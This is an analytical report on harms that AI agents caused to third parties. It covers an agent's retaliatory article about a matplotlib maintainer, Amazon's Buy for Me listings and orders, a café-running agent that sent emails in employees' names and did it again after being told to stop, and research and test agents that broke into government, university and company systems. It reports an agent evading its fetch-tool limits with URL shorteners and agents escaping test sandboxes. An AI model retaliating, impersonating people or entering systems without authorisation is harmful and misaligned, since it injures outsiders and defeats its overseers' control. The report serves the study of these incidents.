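In later discussion the maintainers decided that the speed gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they would not have accepted the code from anyone. John, a commenter on Shambaugh's post, argued that rejecting the code on those grounds would have avoided the dispute, and that a human newcomer would also have been annoyed to lose the time. He has a point about the newcomer. But Shambaugh closed the request before the maintainers reached that conclusion, and a project shouldn't have to find a technical objection before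 enforcing its own rules.

### What the article did to Shambaugh's reputation

Reputational damage is a change in what readers believe about a person or organisation. The victim cannot identify most of those readers, and the damage is hard to measure. The closest thing to a measurement here is Shambaugh's estimate that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent. Those comments generally appeared where someone had linked directly to the agent's article, not where people had read his own post or the full discussion on GitHub.

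That pattern suggests that the article persuaded people who saw only one side. But the count is an informal one by Shambaugh, the person under attack, and people who share an article without context may already agree with it. Some commenters probably believed that projects should judge code without regard to its author, a respectable opinion that doesn't require believing anything false about Shambaugh. So the article probably misled some commenters, but fewer than a quarter.

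Shambaugh doesn't think these readers were foolish. He calls the article well-crafted and emotionally compelling, and he points out that nobody can check every claim they read. Long personal attacks used to take work to research and write, which is one reason strangers seldom published them about people who weren't famous. An agent can now produce one in the time it takes to review a small code change.

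A second false account followed within days, when the technology site Ars Technica covered the dispute and attributed several quotations to Shambaugh that he had never written. In one, he supposedly warned that inaccurate content "can become part of a persistent public record". Shambaugh's blog blocks AI programs from reading it, and he guessed that the reporters had asked a chatbot for quotations and that it made them up when it couldn't open the page. Ars Technica took the article down and admitted in a brief statement that AI had fabricated the quotations.

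Journalists chose to publish the invented quotations, so the quotations don't count as harm by an agent. They do show how quickly someone can lose control of their reputation. Within a few days of closing a pull request, Shambaugh had to correct an anonymous agent's claims about his motives, and then quotations that a well-known publication had falsely attributed to him.

Nothing in Shambaugh's posts suggests that he lost work over the article, and most commenters on his blog supported him. He was unusually well placed to respond because he recognised the text as machine-written, had his own blog, and was sought out by reporters. A person without those advantages might first hear of such an article from a prospective employer. Shambaugh also worried about how another AI agent would interpret the article if it searched for his name, which could well happen when a company uses software to screen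 applicants.

### How much came from the operator

At first nobody knew who ran the agent. People argued about whether it had written the article unprompted or on a human's instructions, and much of the argument concerned a file called SOUL.md.

OpenClaw gives each agent this file as a description of its personality and sends the text to the model with the agent's other instructions. The standard version includes instructions to "be genuinely helpful", to "have opinions" and to "be resourceful before asking". It also contains the lines "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." Both the operator and the agent can rewrite the file, and the standard text includes an invitation for the agent to update it as it learns who it is.

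Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh suggested how such a file might lead to an attack without anyone ordering one. In his scenario, the operator had described the agent as a specialist in scientific code who would help open-source projects and write about the experience. When a maintainer rejected its work because it was an AI, the model might have treated the rejection as an attack on its identity and its goal of being helpful. A public complaint would then be a resourceful and opinionated response.

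A human may instead have asked for the article, or written into the file that the agent should retaliate against people who crossed it. Shambaugh thought this entirely possible but didn't think it changed much. He argued that the agent had been willing to write the article either way, whereas ChatGPT or Claude would refuse a similar request made on their own websites.

A commenter on his post, who signed as "ag", answered that the difference is very important and that the refusals prove little. The commenter argued that a person who wanted such an article would ask for an emotional response against discrimination rather than a manipulative hit piece, and that a chatbot might well write one. This is a good objection, and it affects whether the case belongs in this report. If the operator wanted Shambaugh attacked, the agent was a tool for deliberate harassment and the harm was not unintended.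 *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026) linked to Shambaugh's story, and a reader named Daniel Feenberg replied that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt.

The operator later came forward anonymously. According to Shambaugh's post about it, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, they called the agent a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software. They gave the agent its own accounts and ran it on a sandboxed virtual machine, a simulated computer closed off from their own data. They switched between models from several companies so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing.

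The operator denied ordering the article or reading it before the agent published it. They described their supervision as a few short messages, and when the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually told it to answer without asking first. Once people started complaining about the article, the operator told the agent to act more professionally. They did not explain why they left the agent running for six days after the article appeared.

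The operator also released the personality file, which differed from the standard version mainly in tone. It described the agent as a god of scientific programming and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to back down when it was right, and not to let humans or other AIs intimidate it. It also included instructions not to be obnoxious or leak private information. It contained no instruction to retaliate against anyone and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. The operator could not say which lines they had written and which the agent had changed later.

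If this account is accurate, the operator made an attack more likely without asking for one. An agent told never to back down, given a blog and left to publish without review was going to respond badly to a rejection sooner or later. That is fairly serious carelessness, but it is different from wanting to hurt Shambaugh.

The operator's account may not be accurate, since the operator is anonymous and has an obvious reason to blame the agent. But the story is hardly flattering to the operator, and the timing fits it. Shambaugh had asked for an analysis of the hours at which the agent was active, and his third post, *Forensics and More Fallout*, described more than two days of activity around the clock, with the attack published about eight hours in. A person pretending to be an agent would have had to sleep during that time. However, a person could have told the agent to write the attack in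 a one-line message, and the pattern of activity would not reveal it. It seems more likely than not that the agent wrote the article without being asked, though not by a wide margin.

Better evidence could exist:

| Evidence | What it would show | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's messages to the agent between the closed request and the article | Whether the operator asked for a response, and in what words | The operator; each model company has only part of the record |
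| Dated copies of the personality file | Who wrote the line about not backing down, and when | The operator, if the software kept old versions |
| The model's output while it was researching Shambaugh | Whether it treated the article as a way to get its code accepted | The operator and the company whose model was in use |
| Repeated trials with the same file and a similar rejection | How often an agent attacks a maintainer when nobody asks it to | Anyone with the file and access to the models |

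The messages would come closest to settling the matter if the operator released all of them and a model company could confirm its part. The trials would not depend on the operator's honesty. Researchers could run them offline with a fictional maintainer, so nobody else would have an article written about them. If agents attacked the maintainer in, say, one trial in five, the operator's story would become quite believable. If that never happened in a thousand trials, the story would look doubtful, although the trials would still not show what happened on February 11.

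### What "unintended" means in the two cases

The Philadelphia agent had nothing to gain and no target, since software had picked the page at random and the false statement named nobody. The matplotlib agent wrote an article about the one person who had turned it down. It looked for material to use against him and delivered the article to the place where the rejection had happened. People would readily call the article deliberate if a human had written it.

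Both cases can still count as unintended harm if no developer, operator, user or attacker wanted the harm, however purposeful the agent's behaviour looked. The matplotlib agent's actions were all directed at a particular person, whether or not a model can want anything.

This affects who gets hurt. Mistakes like the false tip affect whoever happens to own the page, and many of them will do no harm. Behaviour like the matplotlib agent's is aimed at people who refuse an agent something, so the likely victims are maintainers, forum moderators and clerks who enforce a rule. They may become less willing to enforce it. Shambaugh regarded the article as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. It didn't work on him, but it might work on a volunteer with less patience for public arguments.

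Better models may also affect the two behaviours differently. A more capable model should be more likely to recognise that someone will read a police form. But greater capability would also help an agent find more damaging material about a person and present it more persuasively, unless its training or operator stopped it.

An operator's intentions can also change during a single case. Anthropic took a risk by deliberately sending a model to random live pages, but for more than two months it did not know that the model had submitted a false tip. The matplotlib operator may never have wanted the article written, but they knew about the attack once the complaints arrived. They could then have taken the article down and switched the agent off, but they chose to keep the agent running.

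## Orders, purchases and listings that businesses did not agree to

The article about Scott Shambaugh affected what other people believed about him. An agent can also take over decisions that belong to a business. An owner may find her goods on sale somewhere she had chosen to avoid, or spend a morning cancelling orders that nobody meant to place. The harm is a loss of control over these decisions, which a shop can suffer even if a listing it never agreed to brings in an extra sale.

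The largest documented case involves a public product, Amazon's Buy for Me.

### How Shop Direct and Buy for Me work

Amazon runs two linked programmes for goods that it doesn't sell itself. Shop Direct puts other shops' products into Amazon's search results, with a button that sends the customer to the shop's own website. Buy for Me, which Amazon began testing in April 2025, adds an AI agent that makes the purchase on that website for the customer. A purchase goes through four stages:

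1. Amazon's software copies a product's details from the shop's public website and turns them into a listing.
2. A customer opens the listing, taps "Buy for Me" and confirms the address, taxes, delivery charge and payment card on an Amazon checkout page.
3. The agent goes to the shop's website and fills in the checkout form with the customer's name, address and card details. It gives a proxy email address ending in buyforme.amazon.
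4. The shop receives the order, sends the goods, and deals with returns and complaints.

Amazon said at the launch that the agent runs on Amazon's Nova models and Anthropic's Claude models. In the terms used earlier, Amazon is the operator, the customer is the user and the shop is a third party.

The first stage leaves room for mistakes. Morton's *Amazon's "Buy For Me" Agentic AI Sparks Backlash* reproduces Amazon's answers to sellers' questions, in which Amazon warns that it may modify titles and descriptions for display in its app. Amazon also refreshes the listings "regularly", so a listing can be out of date between refreshes.

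The shop doesn't have to decide anything at the fourth stage, because its checkout accepts an order from anyone with a valid card. Sarah Burzio, who runs a stationery business, noticed a flurry of orders from gibberish email addresses around Christmas 2025. She told Bloomberg's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026) that she hadn't worried at first, because the orders came from customers, but then people began to complain.

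### What shop owners found

Angie Chua founded the stationery brand Bobo Design Studio in 2016 and had since avoided selling on Amazon. In late December 2025 she noticed unusual orders, many for products that were out of stock or discontinued. She traced them to Buy for Me and found her catalogue on Amazon, according to Modern Retail's *Brands are upset that ‘Buy For Me’ is featuring their products* (2026). The listing for one vinyl sticker showed a pair of trousers, which Chua has never sold. She believed AI had produced some of the pictures. Amazon says it doesn't generate AI images of brands' products, and the source of the trousers picture remains unclear.

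Chua posted a video about it on December 28, and other owners searched for their own brands. Amanda Stewart found that Amazon was listing all of the products from her children's clothing company, Mochi Kids, about 4,000 in total. She had received around 16 Buy for Me orders since November and had sent some of them out before she realised where they came from. Emi Moon found that Amazon was listing everything from her digital art brand, Peachie Kei, including the gift cards.

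Mochi Kids also sells other companies' goods, and the listings caused Stewart trouble with a supplier that forbids its retailers to sell on Amazon. The supplier found its products there and contacted her, and she had to persuade it that she hadn't broken the agreement. Many independent brands have similar clauses in their contracts, so a shop could lose a supplier over a listing it didn't know about.

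Sammy Gorin, a New York artist who sells paper goods, keeps her wholesale prices in a password-protected part of her website, where retailers must submit a certificate before they can buy free of sales tax. When she tried Amazon's Buy for Me, she was able to buy a product taken from that section. Shoppers who did the same could leave her owing tax, and her retailers' customers might refuse to pay full price once they had seen the wholesale price. Amazon says it uses public information. Either the wholesale pages were easier to reach than Gorin thought, or Amazon's software accessed pages it shouldn't have.

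SiliconANGLE's *Amazon’s AI agents spark backlash from retailers* (2026) reports that Hitchcock Paper, a stationery shop in Virginia, received dozens of orders for a stress ball it doesn't sell. It seems unlikely that the shop's checkout would accept an order for something that isn't in its catalogue. In IBTimes UK's *Amazon's AI Hypocrisy*, the shop warns that the agent risks selling things a shop doesn't have while the shop "has no idea it's sending the wrong items". This suggests that customers may have chosen a stress ball on Amazon and the agent ordered some other product on the shop's site. The shop would then have sent what the order form showed and learned of the mistake only when a customer complained.

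Nobody has a reliable count of the businesses affected. Chua's survey drew 145 responses from brands that believed Amazon had listed them without consent, and she told reporters that more than 180 businesses had contacted her. The two groups probably overlap, and both consist mostly of people who had heard about her video. Both figures count listings made without consent, not shops that received a wrong order. The programme grew from 65,000 products at launch to more than 500,000 by November 2025.

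### Amazon's reply and the opt-out

Amazon responded that it was still testing both programmes, that they help small businesses reach new customers, and that it had received positive feedback. It takes no commission on Buy for Me purchases, and it says its systems check that items are in stock and correctly priced. Businesses can opt out by email, and Amazon says it then removes their products promptly.

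Chua opted out, and Amazon took her listings down within a few days. She still found "shell" listings, with jumbled titles and descriptions made of keywords from her originals, and worried that they would divert searches from her site. EcommerceBytes points out that the opt-out appears to be all or nothing, so a shop that doesn't want an agent at its checkout must also give up visitors from Shop Direct.

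Some owners found a technical fix. Morton quotes a merchant on Reddit who set up a rule to automatically block any order from a buyforme.amazon address. The rule works only because Amazon uses a recognisable address, and it would not catch an agent that gave the customer's own email address.

The larger objection is that an opt-out protects only businesses that know about the programme. At the launch Amazon wrote that "brands have the choice if they want to participate". Stewart could have opted out from the day Amazon copied her catalogue, but she didn't know that until she saw a stranger's video. Moon wanted Amazon to ask first. The e-commerce analyst Juozas Kaziukėnas told Modern Retail that Amazon normally does something close to that, since brands usually have to apply, accept an invitation or set up their own listings.

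Amazon's position has some merit. A shop with a public website already invites strangers to buy from it, and nobody would object if a customer asked a friend to place the order. Many small shops would also be glad of free advertising. But Chua, Stewart and Moon objected most to the product pages, and a friend placing an order wouldn't put up a page on Amazon with the shop's name on it. Amazon itself doesn't accept that a public website is open to other companies' agents when the site is its own, as its lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity shows.

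### A decision and a set of errors

The shop owners had two separate complaints. Amazon decided to list their shops without asking them, and its automated systems then got some of the listings and orders wrong. Press coverage tends to treat these as a single complaint about AI.

If the software had worked perfectly, the listing for Chua's sticker would not have shown trousers, and she would have received no orders for discontinued goods. But Stewart would still have found 4,000 products on a site she had deliberately avoided, and her supplier would still have written to her. The same would have happened to Stewart if Amazon had hired people to copy the catalogues by hand.

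So the listing without consent isn't an unintended harm by an AI agent, because Amazon wanted the shops' products to appear on Amazon, which is what the owners objected to. It may well have believed that it was doing them a favour. The trouble with Stewart's supplier is less clear. Amazon presumably never thought about resale clauses, and the problem would fit Hoffmann's category of integration harm quite well. But it still followed from a decision by people, with no action by an agent in between.

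The mistaken orders count as unintended harm to third parties. An agent acted on the shop's own website, the shop bore the cost, and neither Amazon nor the customer wanted the wrong item to be sold. The wrong picture and the garbled descriptions are probably unintended harms too, though the software that writes the listings may be a simpler program rather than an agent. Gorin's case is mostly a risk rather than a harm, because the only buyer known to have reached her wholesale prices was Gorin herself.

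But the two faults are connected. An owner who had agreed to take part would have had a reason to check her listings, and would have quickly spotted the trousers. Because Amazon didn't ask owners, the people best able to catch the errors had no reason to look for them. The errors were also harder to recognise, since a shop that hasn't heard of Buy for Me will treat a wrong order as an ordinary one.

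### Buy for Me after January 2026

Amazon kept the programme and made it much bigger. Modern Retail (2026) reported that Amazon opened Shop Direct to product feeds on March 11, 2026. Shops use feeds to send their catalogue, prices and stock levels to other companies. The new feeds update in real time, which should prevent many orders for sold-out items at the shops that use them.

PPC Land contrasts this opt-in model with the earlier listing without consent. Shops that join through a feed do opt in, but Amazon's figures suggest that most of the catalogue arrived some other way. In the same announcement, Amazon said that more than 400,000 merchants had products in Shop Direct and put the total at over 100 million. Customers could buy tens of millions of these through Buy for Me. The feeds could not yet have brought in many of those merchants. Amazon said some had asked to join, but it didn't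 say how many or promise to ask the others.

In early November 2026 Amazon added a free portal, the Shop Direct Merchant Workspace. Merchants who create an account, confirm ownership of a website and share a catalogue can then see which of their products are visible to customers (Schock, 2026, *Amazon Shop Direct*). The portal would have helped Chua, but *Amazon’s Shop Direct Strategy Could Reshape AI Shopping* (Thompson, 2026) reports that its terms give Amazon a worldwide, royalty-free licence to use and adapt the catalogue data. Buy for Me was still running in November, for customers in the United States only.

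Amazon hasn't published an error rate, so it is hard to tell whether shops are better off. If one listing in a thousand had a serious mistake, there would have been about 500 bad listings in November 2025. With 20 million products on Buy for Me, the low end of "tens of millions", the same rate would produce 20,000. The checks would have to make the error rate 40 times lower to keep the number of bad listings at 500.

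### The café in Stockholm

An agent that runs a business can also burden the companies it buys from. In mid-April 2026, Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents by giving them real tools and money, opened a café in Stockholm as a public experiment and put an agent called Mona in charge. Mona hires the staff, orders the supplies and handles the paperwork, while people make the coffee. Andon Labs told Mona to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details itself, according to *The barista is human*, an Associated Press report (Brooks, 2026). At that time Mona ran on Google's Gemini.

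Andon Labs described the first weeks in a May 4 post, which Willison (2026) quotes. The best-known mistakes hurt only the café, such as the 120 eggs Mona ordered for a kitchen with no stove, but others involved outsiders. When Mona got an order wrong, it often sent the supplier several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel it. It also applied to the police for a permit to put tables outside, and enclosed a sketch it had generated without having seen the street. The police sent the application back for revision and later granted the permit. Mona could apply without a person's help because the police's online service didn't require BankID, the electronic ID that Swedes use for official business.

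PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, citing the same post, reports that Mona placed ten separate orders with one supplier of disposable goods in 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees. Mona also wrote to the city's alcohol licensing department in the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would answer a human faster. After Andon Labs told it to stop, it did this again under a different employee's name.

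Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blames the ordering problems on the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Once an old order drops out of that window, Mona no longer has a record of placing it. This convincingly explains the ten orders in two days, and having the software show Mona a list of open orders before each purchase might largely solve that problem. The limited window doesn't explain the sketch or the first borrowed name. Mona had information about whose name it was and a reason for using it.

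The suppliers were in a better position than the shops on Amazon, because they had agreed to sell to the café and could stop. As far as the published accounts show, Andon Labs paid for the surplus goods and the wasted deliveries. The suppliers lost time reading urgent emails and undoing orders, and none has said publicly how much. The police had to do one extra round of review for the permit. The false names seem more serious than the lost time or the extra review, since a licensing official is entitled to know who is making a request, but nobody has reported that they affected a decision.

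*AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, focuses on the staff and says that no direct harm had yet occurred. It is dated April 29, five days before Andon Labs published its account of the suppliers and the police.

Willison objects to the café as he did to the AI Village. He considers it much worse than the thank-you email to Rob Pike, because suppliers had to correct mistakes and the police had to examine a worthless drawing. He again wants a human to approve any action that affects outsiders. Andon Labs calls the café a controlled experiment. That is a fair description for the workers, because the company formally employs them, so their jobs don't depend on Mona's judgement alone. The company has described no similar protection for suppliers or officials.

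A café also has to buy things, so having a person approve every order would be tedious and defeat much of the purpose of using an agent. Two narrower rules would cover most of what went wrong. A person could approve applications to public authorities, which are rare, and the software could hold any second order to the same supplier within a day. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café was still open in November, with fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days the model cost as much to run as the café took in, or more.

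### When an assistant buys the wrong thing

Personal assistants also make mistaken purchases, like the $31 eggs and the swimsuit that Annika Benning hadn't approved. The loss falls first on the user. Andon Labs had an agent called Vendo buy items for a conference on behalf of about 25 Fortune journalists. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Vendo lost track of several orders, noted items as bought when they weren't, and then ordered everything in a rush the night before. The goods arrived in time and the shops made their sales, so no third party seems to have lost anything.

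The loss moves to the shop when the user tries to undo the purchase. If the user returns the goods, the shop refunds the price and often pays the postage. The user can also dispute the charge with the bank that issued the card. If the bank agrees, it takes the money back from the shop in a chargeback, and the shop usually pays a fee as well and may not get the goods back.

Suppose a shop sells an item for $30. The item cost it $12 and the postage $5, and a lost dispute carries a $15 fee. These figures are invented, but they show how unequal the outcomes are:

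| What the customer does | Result for the shop |
|---|---|
| Keeps the item | Gains $13 |
| Returns it in good condition, with the shop paying $5 for return postage | Loses $10 |
| Wins a dispute and keeps the item | Loses $32 |

One lost dispute wipes out the profit from about two and a half good sales. If 28 of every 100 orders ended in a lost dispute, the shop would lose $896 on them and make $936 on the other 72, for a net profit of $40.

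The merchant on Reddit who blocked Amazon's orders reported that 28% of Buy for Me orders had ended in chargebacks so far. The merchant also said that Amazon had listed the products at a markup, which is hard to reconcile with Amazon's statement that shops control their prices. Buy for Me seems likely to produce disputes, because a customer who believes they bought from Amazon may not recognise a small shop's name on a card statement and may have trouble reaching the shop. EcomCrew's *Amazon's "Buy for Me" Feature Draws Scrutiny From Independent Sellers* describes a relay that forwards messages between buyer and seller, but another Reddit merchant said that four of eight buyers had telephoned to ask where their parcels were. That merchant suspected that shipping notices weren't reaching the proxy addresses.

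This evidence is thin. The merchant with the 28% rate had received only about a dozen orders, so the rate represents perhaps three or four disputes, and both merchants are anonymous. Retail Gazette's *Amazon accused of listing goods from other websites without consent* reports that two retailers told the Financial Times about complaints over mispriced or mislabelled goods. It also notes that sellers have to handle returns even when Amazon caused the error. None of these accounts includes a shop's financial records. The evidence on personal assistants is weaker still, because it comes from buyers, who have no reason to find out what a return cost the shop. Shops generally can't tell an agent's mistaken purchase from one that a person regretted, unless the order carries a mark like Amazon's proxy address.

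## Agents that entered outside computer systems while doing ordinary work

Amazon's agent used shops' checkouts more or less as their owners intended, even when the order was wrong, because a checkout exists to take orders from strangers. Other agents have reached data or functions that a system's owner had not opened to them. This harms the owner's interest in keeping its systems secure, even if the agent damages nothing.

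OpenAI and Anthropic both found that agents doing research had got into other organisations' computers in 2026. The agents had ordinary goals, such as finding out what a country spends on healthcare, and nobody had told them to break into anything. The evidence for these cases is much better than the thin evidence that the gym agent entered an outside system when it cancelled another member's booking.

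Website owners rarely write down everything a visitor may do. They put some information on public pages, protect some with a password or a fee, and leave the rest on the server, where they assume visitors can't see it. The software may enforce these choices badly. A flaw in a form can let a visitor run commands on the server, or a page can include a credential that gives more access than the owner realised. An agent that gets in through a mistake like this still doesn't have the owner's permission.

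### The Medicare statistics portal

The government agency Services Australia runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It also runs the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures on what Medicare pays for. Anyone can download reports from the site anonymously, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026).

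In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was assigned to research medical spending in a test on the live internet. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) describes the test as part of "internal training and evaluation", and the agent ran without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. The most detailed account is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November.

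The agent first tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a national statistics agency. It then entered the Medicare portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19, Australian time. Accounts differ on the date because it was still June 18 in the United States.

On September 10, nearly three months later, OpenAI emailed Services Australia to explain what the agent had done. Without an account or password, the agent had got the server to carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. The agent read parts of the site's internal program files and settings and obtained a list of files. It also created a small test file on the server and read it back. Program files have no obvious use in studying medical spending, so the agent was presumably looking for more data.

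OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient-level records, personal information or credentials, or that it had deleted data or left itself a way back in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said there was no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information, and described the portal's contents as non-sensitive statistics (Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal*). Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, write that the portal contained private information. Neither account supports this if "private" means information about patients. The non-public material that OpenAI listed concerned how the website worked.

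When Albanese announced the incident in late September, he said the agent had also written files to an internal server. Novaknown pointed out that OpenAI's published account did not support this and that the claim was still under forensic investigation. But an email later obtained by ABC News shows that OpenAI had told Services Australia about a test file two weeks before Albanese spoke. The only remaining discrepancy is that Albanese said "files" and OpenAI reported one small file.

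Security staff at Services Australia also confirmed on September 15 that the vulnerability existed, with help from penetration testers, specialists who attack a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses. So both sides agree on how the agent got in. The evidence on what it left alone is somewhat weaker, because it began with OpenAI's review of its own records, and OpenAI had an interest in the answer. But Albanese, who had no reason to protect the company, said there had been no "broader compromises" to the country's network. The government has since set up a taskforce and had its agencies carry out a rapid review.

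Albanese called the incident a hack, as did the headline of Coker (2026), *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. Novaknown considers the established record "narrower than the rhetoric", since the site exists to give statistics to the public. That caution is fair if "hack" suggests stolen medical histories. However, the word still seems reasonable because the agent did more than download public reports. It also ran instructions on the server and read files that Services Australia had never published. OpenAI has apologised and accepts that its models accessed Australian government websites "in ways they were not authorised to".

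### Other government websites

Smalley and Greig report that, besides the Medicare portal, the agents breached Victoria's health department and the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. OpenAI did not consider the agent's activity at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare serious enough to disclose, because it "seemed consistent with public access".

This seems to differ from the timeline in Information Age, in which the agent tried to get the institute's non-public data. Both can be true, since an agent that tries to get non-public data and fails has still seen only public data. A failed attempt is a hazard rather than an incident, unless the institute's staff noticed it and had to spend time investigating it.

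The same distinction applies to two American cases that Smalley and Greig mention. OpenAI's agents tried and failed to breach the Department of Education's website, which is again a hazard. They also copied publicly accessible data from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, without authorisation from the people training them. The agents may have disobeyed OpenAI, but reading data that a regulator publishes for anyone to read doesn't harm the regulator's security.

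This kind of trouble is likely at statistics agencies and health departments, which hold detailed records but publish only part of them, often as totals, because finer detail could identify people. An agent researching health or crime will therefore often find a table with most of the data it needs on the website of an agency that is deliberately withholding the rest.

### A university server, a property map and a database with a fee

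Anthropic's report of October 9, 2026 includes three research cases of the same kind at unnamed organisations. The table relies on Bot Mutiny's summary, which quotes from the report. The model was Claude Mythos Preview in the university case and Claude Mythos 5 in the other two.

| System | What the agent was trying to do | What stood in its way | The line it crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A university's server | Carry out a scientific analysis with a tool that the university hosted | It could not reach the tool | It used flaws in a script on the server to run its own commands there |
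| A local government's property map | Get the data behind the map | The server required an access token | It took working tokens from the map's settings file and sent requests straight to the server |
| A state agency's database | Collect figures for an Anthropic researcher's statistics project | The agency charged a fee | It got a token from the agency's public dashboard and used it to query the database without paying |

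The university case is the clearest. The agent was trying to use a tool that the university may well have been happy for outsiders to use. A scientist who found the tool unavailable would have tried again later or emailed whoever maintained it. Being able to run commands on a server gives far more access than using one tool, because it can expose whatever else the server holds. The agent did not need most of that access, and the university had not offered any of it.

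The map case is also a violation, though a milder one than at the university, because the owner's wishes are less clear. An access token is a string of characters that a server accepts as proof that a request is allowed, and web developers often give a public map one so that it can fetch its data. The local government presumably put the tokens in the settings file for that purpose, and a visitor who has to search the file for a token should suspect that the owner did not mean to hand it out. But if outsiders could read the file, the tokens weren't hidden very well, and someone could argue that the local government had in effect published them.

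Anthropic's report also includes cases in which Claude used URL shorteners, which turn a long web address into a short one, to get around limits in its page-fetching tool. These limits restricted Anthropic's own agent, so the cases are mainly a problem for Anthropic rather than for the owner of an outside system.

The fee case is very probably the one in the US state of Georgia that the news site Axios reported on October 25. Both accounts include a statistics project, a token and data that a state normally sells. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall, Anthropic Confirms* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that Claude requested the token "without being asked to". Claude got the token from an old version of the agency's website, which issued one to visitors, and used it to retrieve total vote counts. Anthropic said that Claude did not enter the voter registration system,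 change any voting records or retrieve the records of individual voters.

Whether Georgia lost anything is in dispute. Axios attributed its account of the paywall to both Anthropic and Georgia officials. *Anthropic's Claude AI Reached Georgia's Election Data* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that Georgia's secretary of state's office then said the information was available on its free public Data Hub. Both accounts could be right if the state gives away the totals and charges for a more detailed or convenient form of them. Comparing the figures Claude retrieved with those on the Data Hub would settle the matter. If they were the same, the state lost no money it could reasonably have expected, and the harm was close to zero.

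Anthropic's spokesperson also seems to have described the setting in two ways. In Reuters' *Anthropic’s Claude accessed Georgia state vote count information behind paywall, Axios reports* (2026), the spokesperson says the event happened "in a training run", but according to the statement in Bot Mutiny, the model was "being used internally for a statistics project". The difference matters because nobody is waiting for the results of a training run, whereas a researcher who asks an agent to collect public data is doing what a paying customer might do. The October report refers to a researcher's project, so "use inside an AI company" seems the better label. That makes the fee case more informative about ordinary use than the Medicare case, though its effects were much smaller.

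To Anthropic's knowledge, none of the cases in its October report involved customer data. The company considers them significantly less severe than the break-ins during its hacking evaluations.

### When the task was to attack

Those evaluations, and similar ones at other companies, did more damage to outsiders. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reached real organisations when their task was to attack a practice target. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because its web address matched the name of the fictional target. The model took credentials and entered a database containing several hundred rows of the company's live data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about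 an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model stole that company's credentials and used them to go further into its network. A third model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. In a fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained administrator access to an outside system, changed settings and read personal information, according to OffSeq's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026), a summary of a trade-press story. OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Google's Gemini guessed its way into the websites of three companies, though Google says it stopped each time (Bot Mutiny). In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately left internet access on, Mythos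 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)).

These cases are worse for the victims, but they are weaker evidence of what an agent does when someone asks it for a report. The models had been told to break into something. In Anthropic's four incidents, they had also been wrongly told that they were offline, which made a real company's server look like part of the exercise, and they ran without the safeguards that Anthropic says would have blocked the attacks. In the research cases, the agents broke in without being told to. Customers are also far more likely to ask for health spending figures than for an attack on a network. The comparison isn't perfect, because OpenAI's research agent also lacked the usual safeguards, and Anthropic found that the models were reckless in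 some of the hacking runs, which could well carry over to other work.

### Is access without damage a harm?

On June 20, 2026, the day after the agent's visit, the Medicare portal was presumably working as well as before, and no patient had lost any privacy. Neither Services Australia nor the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach after its July review of the hacking tests had noticed anything. One could reasonably ask what an owner has lost if it can't tell that anything happened. It may even have gained, because it eventually learned of a serious flaw in its website, and many companies pay outside researchers to find such flaws.

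When an agent enters an outside system, somebody has to investigate. After Services Australia's security team found OpenAI's email on September 11, it had to check whether the flaw was real, and analysts in the agency's round-the-clock operations centre worked on the case overnight. The chief information security officer warned other executives, and the agency brought in its penetration testers while staff repaired and hardened the system. All this happened before the taskforce and the rapid review.

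The agent is not responsible for all of that cost, because the flaw already existed and Services Australia would have had to fix it whoever reported it. But the agency also had to work out what the agent had read, written and taken, and it could not simply accept an assurance from the company whose agent had broken in. A report from a security researcher who had only spotted the flaw would have required much less of this work. The agent's intentions have little to do with the cost, because someone who finds an unexpected file on a government server has to assume the worst until the evidence rules it out.

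The OpenAI agent was only partly like a helpful security researcher. Researchers who have an owner's permission to look for flaws usually follow the owner's published rules, do no more than they need to prove the problem, and report it quickly. The agent did not report anything. The flaw stayed open for about 12 weeks before OpenAI's email arrived, and anyone else could have found it during that time. Services Australia benefited from the discovery, but it would have benefited more if it had been told in June.

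The loss of confidentiality is a separate harm, and it occurs whether or not the owner notices. Services Australia had kept its program files and settings private, and such files can help an attacker by showing how a system works and where it might be weak. The agency can repair the flaw but cannot undo the agent's reading of the files. OpenAI could also describe what the model had read, which suggests that the company's logs contained at least some of the material, or a record of it. If so, the agency has to trust OpenAI to protect or delete it.

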